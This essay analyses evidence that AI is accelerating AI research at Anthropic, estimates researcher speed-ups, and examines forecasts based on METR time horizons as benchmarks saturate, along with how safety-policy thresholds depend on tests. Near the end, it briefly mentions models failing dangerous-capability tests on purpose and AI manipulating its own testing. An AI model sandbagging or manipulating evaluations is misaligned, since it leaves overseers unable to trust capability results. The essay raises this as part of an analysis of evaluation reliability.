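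In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that data on unreleased internal models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that interpretation.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution is much less certain than the speed-up itself. It guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, so the 80% mostly reflects researchers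 who work faster with AI.

Readers can't check the reasoning behind that number. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even with the full evidence, METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

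Some reasons remain to trust the conclusion. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result also agrees with Anthropic's private view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was below a factor of two, while the private version of the same report had a central estimate just under two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

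This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because both organisations relied on Anthropic's data. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

I would not treat "twice as fast" as a measurement in the way that a benchmark score is one.

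A few people who saw detailed evidence made this judgment, and the public part of that evidence is also consistent with a speed-up of 1.4.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about ten times, and each step of the argument depends on an assumption. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

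**Only software progress has sped up.** Capability grows through more training compute and better software, and their growth rates add up. If software supplied a share s of the earlier growth and total progress is now a times as fast, software progress must be 1 + (a − 1)/s times as fast. If total progress is twice as fast, software progress is 3 times as fast if software's share was a half, and 2.5 times as fast if it was two thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

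**Labour and experiments matter equally.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple formula Cotra uses, software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If compute grows no faster than before, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a fixed boost to labour would gradually lose its effect. Anthropic has kept up the faster pace for several months, so Cotra concludes that the labour boost may now need to be about tenfold.

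This means researchers get ten days of work done in one day. A company would gain less from having ten times as many staff, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

Labour must have sped up by more than overall progress, as argued, but the squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. The following numbers are based on the assumption that software's earlier share was a half, and they leave out the last step.

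| Speed-up of overall progress due to AI | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 (a doubling, with AI responsible for 80%) | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore gives a result between 2.6 and 25. The result also depends on other assumptions. Kwa (2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which labour counts slightly more than compute, and applies the doubling directly to research progress. A doubling then requires a labour speed-up of only about 3.5.

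Kwa also made an estimate from the opposite direction, starting from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps only with that, a standard economic formula gives a total speed-up of √8, or about 2.8.

That could be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same result and people now write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. A rough central figure from METR's 2025 trial is that code written with AI is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, the speed-up falls to around 2. The unadjusted figure could also be too low, because AI probably helps with other work too. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5.

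By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up would take 100 times as much code if the rest of the work became no more productive. With eight times as much code, AI would have to make the rest of the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results, 12.5 times as productive. Code output has probably risen since the spring, but Cotra's figure still implies that AI helps a great deal with the part of research where models' abilities are most in doubt.

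Cotra notes that the estimate agrees with informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold speed-up. This agreement adds little support, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of AI use, warns that respondents find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately, and the developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. AI has probably made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, but the evidence doesn't distinguish well between three times and ten.

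### Why the speed-up may not compound

Cotra's larger worry is that better models will speed researchers up even more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But doubled progress doesn't show that r is above 1, because a large influx of labour speeds up progress for a while whatever r is. If r is 0.5, the new labour brings the next doubling of efficiency much sooner, but the doubling after that takes four times as much research.

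Experiments may be the tightest limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. In the interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, so abundant AI labour would not speed up progress enormously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to lag behind these gains because research has many potential bottlenecks.

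Kwa's analysis contains a partial reply. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time and every piece of other work needed a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then only double the time for other work, so researchers could use at most twice as much code. They actually wrote eight times as much, so other work can't be such a strict bottleneck unless most of the new code is nearly worthless. This doesn't show whether computing power is a bottleneck.

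Computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if labour stays the same. Progress can therefore remain fast, or accelerate, even with r below 1. That progress would then depend on new data centres, which companies can't build as quickly as they can copy software.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest evidence against an early slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR was able to test for them.

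### Shorter horizons on real work

Ramez Naam objects that benchmark trends greatly overstate how well AI does real research. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons at 80% success and compared them with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September 2026, Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

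Naam discusses one reply, that the ECI may not be the best index for this purpose. METR's own results allow a rough check. METR put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, or 40 hours, at 50% success. With the two slopes that fitted Claude Opus 4.6, this corresponds to 4 or 9 hours at 80% success, which is 20 or 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 133 therefore looks like a product of the conversion, but a ratio of about 33 is plausible.

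Another reply is that some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask for something that can't be done, or leave out information that the model needs. METR and other test makers try to remove such tasks, but a company's records of daily work include them. If 17.5% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 97% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with slope β = 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 32, almost the whole gap that Naam found for OpenAI, but only halves the 50% horizon. Comparing 50% horizons would therefore show whether impossible tasks explain the gap. If the gap at 50% were much larger than twofold, models really would be worse at real work.

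OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's suite, which supports Naam on the direction of the gap. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) calls the models' performance uneven but also says coding agents are accelerating AI research. In September, OpenAI said its system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

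These statements are compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. With the same slope of 0.6, a model that completes 80% of 12-minute tasks also completes half of two-hour tasks and 18% of tasks that take 24 working hours. One success in five on a three-day task saves a researcher a lot of time if failed attempts are quick to spot, but almost none if checking takes a day. An 80% horizon measures how far people can rely on a model without checking its work, so it is a poor guide to how much the model speeds up research.

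A constant gap also wouldn't affect the pace of progress. If horizons on real work were always a thirty-third of those on benchmarks, both would double equally fast. Naam's more relevant finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. That is evidence against a fast explosion at OpenAI, though four months is a short time and its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which publishes less, so these figures don't contradict METR's assessment.

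### Whether a worn-out test counts as evidence

A saturated test is not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. Models will eventually reach the ceiling of any fixed test whether their progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down, as long as it doesn't stop too early. Scores flatten near the ceiling in all of these cases, so the flattening isn't evidence either way.

Tests now last less long, but that alone doesn't show that AI progress is speeding up, because a test's life also depends on its design. MMLU lasted about four years and Tier 4 fourteen months. If ability rises by one unit a year, the score on a test with a slope of 1 (a measure of how sharply scores rise with ability) takes 5.9 years to go from 5% to 95%. With a slope of 1.5, it takes 3.9 years. The newer benchmarks in the ECI are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so we should expect them to last about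 a third less long even without any acceleration. Test makers also choose tasks that they expect models to manage soon. Shorter lives would be evidence of faster progress only if the tests had similar slopes and started equally far ahead of the best models.

Even then, they would not show that AI was the cause. Outsiders need records of how much research AI does and what that research achieves to determine this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first and last describe inputs to the loop. If companies also published their gains in software efficiency, which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, outsiders could begin to estimate r.

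## Forecasting from a measure near its limit

Forecasters often date a future AI milestone by extending the trend of a measure such as METR's time horizon. If the horizon is now H and doubles every D months, the time until it reaches a target length L is

D × log₂(L/H).

GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. If horizons double every four months, they would reach one work year (2,000 hours) after 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months, around August 2028.

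To turn this into a forecast about the world, people also have to decide which horizon corresponds to the event they care about and how they will later judge whether it happened. The current level, the slope, the link to a real event and the rule for settling the forecast can all become unreliable when the measure nears its limit.

### Which part breaks

The estimate of the current level usually becomes unreliable first, as it did when models outgrew METR's old suite. This error alone has a limited effect, because if the true horizon is half the estimate, every forecast date moves back by only one doubling time. The effect is far larger if the forecaster also uses the newest model to estimate the doubling time. If that estimate comes from comparing Astra with Claude Opus 4.6, an error of a factor of two in Astra's horizon can move the forecast date of a work-year horizon by more than three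 years.

| Astra's true horizon | Doubling time since Opus 4.6 | Time until a work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 9.5 months | 63 months |
| 40 hours | 4.0 months | 23 months |
| 80 hours | 2.6 months | 12 months |

One way to avoid this is to leave out the models that the suite can't measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, drops every model with a horizon above 16 hours, fits a line through the rest, and extends it to horizons of a workday, a work week, a work month and a work year. But a line fitted without the newest models can't show whether the pace has changed recently. The paper calculates its ranges by refitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the models. These ranges leave out the uncertainty from METR's tasks, which is the larger problem near the limit.

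The slope can also change for reasons that no past measurement would reveal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't foresee breakthroughs or plateaus. If horizons grow only as fast as computing power does, building data centres more slowly would also slow the growth of horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this assumption to OpenAI's projections of its computing power and finds that models would reach month-long tasks at 80% success seven years later than a straight-line extrapolation predicts.

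*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and predicts that horizons will soon level off. The S-curve fitted better than the other shapes tried in the same model, but this is weak evidence that growth is about to slow. The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential, so data from that part can't show when growth will slow. Horizons have grown severalfold since the paper appeared in February 2026.

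Predicting a real event from a horizon involves more guesswork. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At four months per doubling, someone who needs 80% success therefore has to wait another 8 to 10 months. If horizons on a company's own work are 33 times shorter than on tests, as Naam found for OpenAI, that adds 20 months. Researchers can check these ratios only while they can still measure both horizons, so when a test nears its limit, it also becomes harder to correct for the gap between tests and work.

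Finally, there may be no result to check the forecast against. METR warns that it may measure a model only some time after its release, or not at all.

### The argument for an infinite horizon

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect it to shrink, and one of their arguments doesn't depend on data. If an AGI can do everything people can do, at least as well, then there is no task length at which people succeed and the AGI fails, so its horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate is always finite, so if such an AGI ever arrives, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point.

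Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes d times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months and d is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into D/(1 − d) months. With D = 4 and d = 0.9, the horizon would therefore become infinite after 40 months. If d = 1, the horizon doubles every D months and never becomes infinite. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours.

| Horizon | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | d = 1.1 |
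|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 7.8 months | 8.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 18 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 1,000 work years | 32 months | 62 months | 137 months |
| Infinite | 40 months | never | never |

The three assumptions give almost the same date for month-long tasks. The dates differ by much less than the errors in METR's measurements, so nobody can estimate d from the next few doublings. By the time the curves are far apart, the tasks take years, and no test contains such tasks. The measure will therefore reach its limit before anyone can use it to estimate d, the number that matters most for the long-range forecast.

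### How much the factor matters in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend and a guess about the horizon an AI needs to be an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire programming staff. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last.

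That last adjustment is d, but the model applies it to the amount of AI progress each doubling needs, not directly to months. With the default settings of the December 2025 version, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With settings chosen to reproduce a fast scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034. METR says that changing d can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

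In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR responded with a model that doesn't use time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If that share is f and people do the rest, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, so automating half the tasks doubles productivity and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that progress wouldn't speed up the way an infinite horizon requires. The median simulation still reached 99% automation in 2032. Most of the inputs are educated guesses, though, and testing the model against past data wouldn't help much, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

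The AI Futures Project also changed its own inputs. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one and shortened the doubling time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they now preferred coding uplift, a measure of how many times faster programmers work with AI. One reason was that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

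In the simple version of the new method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months, so uncertainty about the link changes the forecast much less with this method.

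Uncertainty about the current level changes the forecast more. METR's study of developers found an uplift of at most 1.2, which gives a forecast of 33 months, while Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4, which gives 13. The group has replaced a measure that has a known procedure but an unclear target with one that has a clearer target but a poorly measured starting point. That seems sensible, because experiments can improve the estimate of today's uplift, but no experiment today can show how hard a ten-year task is.

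Its three methods, based on horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates. The same people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement less reassuring, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

### Why the horizon might stay finite

A different picture of how AI agents fail leads to the opposite conclusion. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If it has a 50% chance of completing a task of length T, its chance on a task of length t is

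P = 2^(−t/T).

T works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at success rate p is T × log₂(1/p), which is 0.32T at 80% and about T/70 at 99%. Every horizon is finite unless the risk is zero. Halving the risk doubles every horizon, so if the risk halves at regular intervals, the horizons grow exponentially at a constant rate.

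The early data roughly fitted the constant-risk model, which predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. For Opus 4.6, the ratio was only about 0.1. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure probably falls as a task proceeds.

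*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for every task, doubling the length would square the success rate, to 20%. So the risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

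Repeated attempts at the same tasks could separate the two explanations, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that kind of assumption in four experiments with two open models, using artificial problems whose steps a program could check. Each time the models were asked for twice as many steps, they became less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause much of this effect, so it may be smaller in ordinary work. Nobody yet knows whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a real task.

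Even a falling risk gives an infinite horizon only if it falls fast enough. If an agent has a 10% risk of ruining a project in the first week and half the previous week's risk in each later week, about 81% of its projects never fail, so its 80% horizon is infinite. If the risks are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, their sum grows without limit and the chance of success falls toward zero as projects get longer. An agent that repairs its own mistakes could be very reliable without its risk falling fast enough, because new problems that keep arising in a project bring new chances to fail.

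People also fail more often on longer tasks. Ord notes that in METR's data, human success was about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours. If the risk of failure were constant over time, success would fall to 0.4% by 12 hours, which is eight half-lives (Ord gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip). A mixture of more and less able people could explain some of the difference. METR's contractors also gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so the figures underestimate what people can do. But by the standard METR applies to AI, these people had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. An AI could match them on every task and still have a finite horizon.

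### A prediction or a definition

Supporters can rescue the argument by defining the horizon relative to people, as the task length at which the AI's success rate drops below the human one. An AI that matches people at every length then has an infinite horizon. But this horizon is extremely sensitive to how well people do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calculates that figure (about 845,000 years) for Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's human results. If properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon falls to 35.9 minutes. The post presents this as a reason to collect better human data and does not claim that Claude codes as well as people.

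If we use the relative definition, under which AGI has an infinite horizon, the trend must bend before AGI arrives, but it may not bend soon, or ever. Someone could equally conclude that AI won't reach AGI on its current path. The definition also gives no reason to expect AGI earlier. If a forecaster thought a ten-year horizon was enough for AGI, requiring an infinite one can only delay the forecast date.

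A prediction of acceleration needs to identify a cause. One possible cause is AI's growing help with AI research, which the AI Futures model includes separately. The other is that long tasks may require few skills that shorter ones don't. For example, going from six-minute to one-hour tasks may require many new skills, while going from one-day to ten-day tasks may require hardly any. If models gain skills at a constant rate, each doubling of task length would take less time than the last.

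Cotra argues that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and people nearly always split a year-long one into smaller pieces. If large projects could always be split into small enough pieces, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself be a two-month task. But it may work for a surprisingly large class of software.

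This argument is better than the one from the definition, and experience could refute it. Its weakness is that it treats a skill as something a model either has or lacks. If long projects depend on doing the same things with ever fewer errors, there is no last skill to acquire, and the constant-risk picture applies. Experience with people is a poor guide here. Employers use week-long trials to fill jobs that last years because people who do well in the trial usually do well in the job, but AI models can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs.

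Even a truly infinite relative horizon wouldn't mean unlimited ability. We could measure chess programs by how long a grandmaster would need to think about each move to beat them. That number would have risen steadily for decades, then become infinite when no amount of thinking was enough, though the programs were improving no faster than before. After that, we couldn't use it to tell which program was better. A program rated 3,700 would score about 91% against one rated 3,300, but both would have infinite horizons against people. Similarly, an AI with an infinite horizon might be only slightly better than people at everything and still fail at most of the things they fail at.

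The absolute measure has the reverse problem, because METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years, but many excellent mathematicians had failed, so it isn't a task that people can generally do in seven years. An AI that completed half of all such tasks would have a horizon of only seven years, even though it would be far better than almost any person.

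### How horizon forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of the horizon have missed in both directions. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to an 8-hour horizon by August. The best model, GPT-5, had reached a little over 2 hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so progress had sped up, but by less than those arguments suggested.

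The next forecast erred in the opposite direction. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. This median was above the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, because Cotra allowed for the recent faster pace continuing. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too low and guessed that the year would end with a horizon of more than 100 hours.

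Cotra based the new guess on both the 12-hour estimate and Opus 4.6's results on 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. A time horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, and to 68 hours if it doubled every four. METR's November figure of about a work week lies between these, above Cotra's first median and well below the second guess. But METR obtained it with a new suite that relies on estimated human times, so it is still hard to say which forecast was closer.

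Some METR employees anticipated this problem. In an informal poll of only 10 to 12 people around the end of 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, they gave on average a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. They also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, mainly because METR might not have enough long tasks by then. It is now a matter of judgment whether the new suite is similar enough to the old one to settle the question.

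Broader forecasts have done somewhat better. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measurable predictions in their scenario with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75% as more data came in. That is a respectable result for a forecast many readers had thought wildly fast. But they graded their own work, and the grading did not cover the scenario's most dramatic predictions, which were for 2027.

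### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Well-informed forecasters now disagree by more than a decade about when AI will automate most work. In the August AI Futures update, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

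They based their estimate of 2027 or 2028 on several kinds of evidence, including the trend in AI's research judgment and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. They also reran the AI Futures model and kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027.

That last method deserves caution because it keeps only the simulations that match the measurement, which treats the measurement as exact. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model put the probability of a speed-up that large below 4%. When a noisy measurement conflicts so strongly with earlier expectations, the true value is probably somewhere in between, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. The other methods avoid this problem, but several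 depend on data or reports from Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmation.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also moved to shorter timelines in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast AI has advanced in mathematics. This forecast doesn't depend on a test that has reached its ceiling, since AI is now solving problems that no one had solved. It is uncertain whether progress in mathematics, where a proof is easy to check, will carry over to fields where results are slow or ambiguous.

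The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. The forecasts differ partly because full automation demands more than automating AI research or office work. But Erdil's 20% is also lower than the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, even though it concerns a similar level of ability and allows an extra year. All three forecasts date from the same month, so access to newer results can't explain the gap. The forecasters disagree about the extent to which faster research leads to broader ability, and a higher score on an exhausted benchmark can't settle that disagreement.

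### Wording a forecast that outlasts its measure

Question writers commonly handle a missing measurement by cancelling the question, which makes the forecast conditional on getting an answer. This biases the forecast if fast progress makes the measure more likely to fail. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the test fails to give a measurement 70% of the time under fast progress but only 10% of the time under slow progress. The question then has a 60% chance of getting an answer, the same as in the METR poll. In those cases, progress is fast only 25% of the time. A forecaster who thinks fast progress has a 50% chance should therefore answer "25%", and readers will think the forecaster expects slow progress.

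A forecast is better if it gives separate probabilities for yes, no and no usable measurement. The question can also specify in advance how to treat a measurement with a wide margin of error. If the question is whether the horizon will pass 32 hours, a result with a lower limit above 32 would count as yes, one with an upper limit below 32 as no, and anything else as unclear. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" then wouldn't count as a no just because the suite lacked longer tasks.

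A forecast's wording should also describe the event itself, with the benchmark as one way to detect it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praises Anthropic for making predictions but asks for more precise ones, along with intermediate predictions that people can check before the final date. It states exactly what would count as the prediction coming true, then gives that about a 6% chance. Intermediate predictions are especially useful for a claim that growth is faster than exponential, because the forecaster has to state when a constant doubling time would stop fitting the data.

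One possible forecast about year-long software work is that, by the end of 2028, an AI system on public sale will complete at least 10 of 20 software projects without human help. Each project must have taken a professional team at least 2,000 hours, and an independent organisation must choose the projects after the system's release. A project counts as complete if its original client says they would have accepted the result. If nobody has run this trial by June 2029, three judges named in advance decide from the available evidence whether the system would probably have passed, and they may answer that they can't tell. The forecaster gives a probability for each answer (yes, no and can't tell) and sets a budget limit for the AI, because a system that cost a billion dollars per project could pass the test but would be too expensive to replace anyone.

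## Policy that depends on test results

Developers and governments also rely on measurements of AI to decide which models need safeguards. A developer may promise stronger protections once a model can do something dangerous, and a law may impose duties on developers of models above a certain size. Such rules work only while someone can tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

### From a test result to a duty

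A developer's safety policy usually starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and describes a capability that would make the harm much more likely. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one such capability is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. The developer chooses tests that any model with this capability should pass, and tries hard to get the model to pass them. If the model clearly fails, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it passes, the developer has to add protections before release or find other evidence that the model lacks the capability. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy worked this way, allowing Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place.

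Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. Testers can't let a model help with a real attack, so they use substitutes. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps, some with a model's help and some without. Exam questions about laboratory work cost less. A model that can't answer them can hardly guide a novice, but answering them all doesn't show that it would recognize when the novice has contaminated a sample.

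Because the substitute test is easier than the dangerous task, models stop clearly failing it before they become dangerous. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, the test has a difficulty of 3 and the dangerous task a difficulty of 5, both with a slope of 2. If the developer counts a score below 20% as a clear failure, models stop clearly failing once their ability passes 2.3. They reach a 50% chance of succeeding at the dangerous task 2.7 years later. During that period, the test can't show whether a model is harmless. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 16 months.

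A developer can add the safeguards anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. This works well when the safeguard is a fairly small burden, like a filter that blocks some questions about biology. But it works badly when the policy requires a company to stop training, because the company would be making a huge sacrifice merely for lack of evidence.

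### Whether rule-out evidence is running out

In early 2026, some evaluators argued that benchmarks were losing their ability to rule out dangerous capabilities. They expected that, at the current pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule them out for frontier models by mid-2027.

Anthropic had used automated tests to show that earlier models couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model couldn't fully automate that job. They knew the work and the model well, but their employer wanted to release it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* calls the release correct but warns that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and may not give the right answer for later models.

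Results from later models support the prediction for tests of self-contained work. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that result cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. Even its 39% on the newer vulnerabilities is far too high to be reassuring.

For long or open-ended work, the prediction looks too pessimistic. Astra still fails most of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index, and METR's researchers found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A model that can't design a useful evaluation probably can't replace a whole research staff, so these results still rule out an important capability. But they provide little evidence about weapons, where a model might need to help with only one difficult step.

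Low scores may also become harder to trust, and a harder test doesn't help if a model fails it on purpose. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its own standard for sabotage risk, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

### Anthropic's move from scores to a rate of progress

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming fixed tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It made this change partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the month Opus 4.6 came out, and now says it can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

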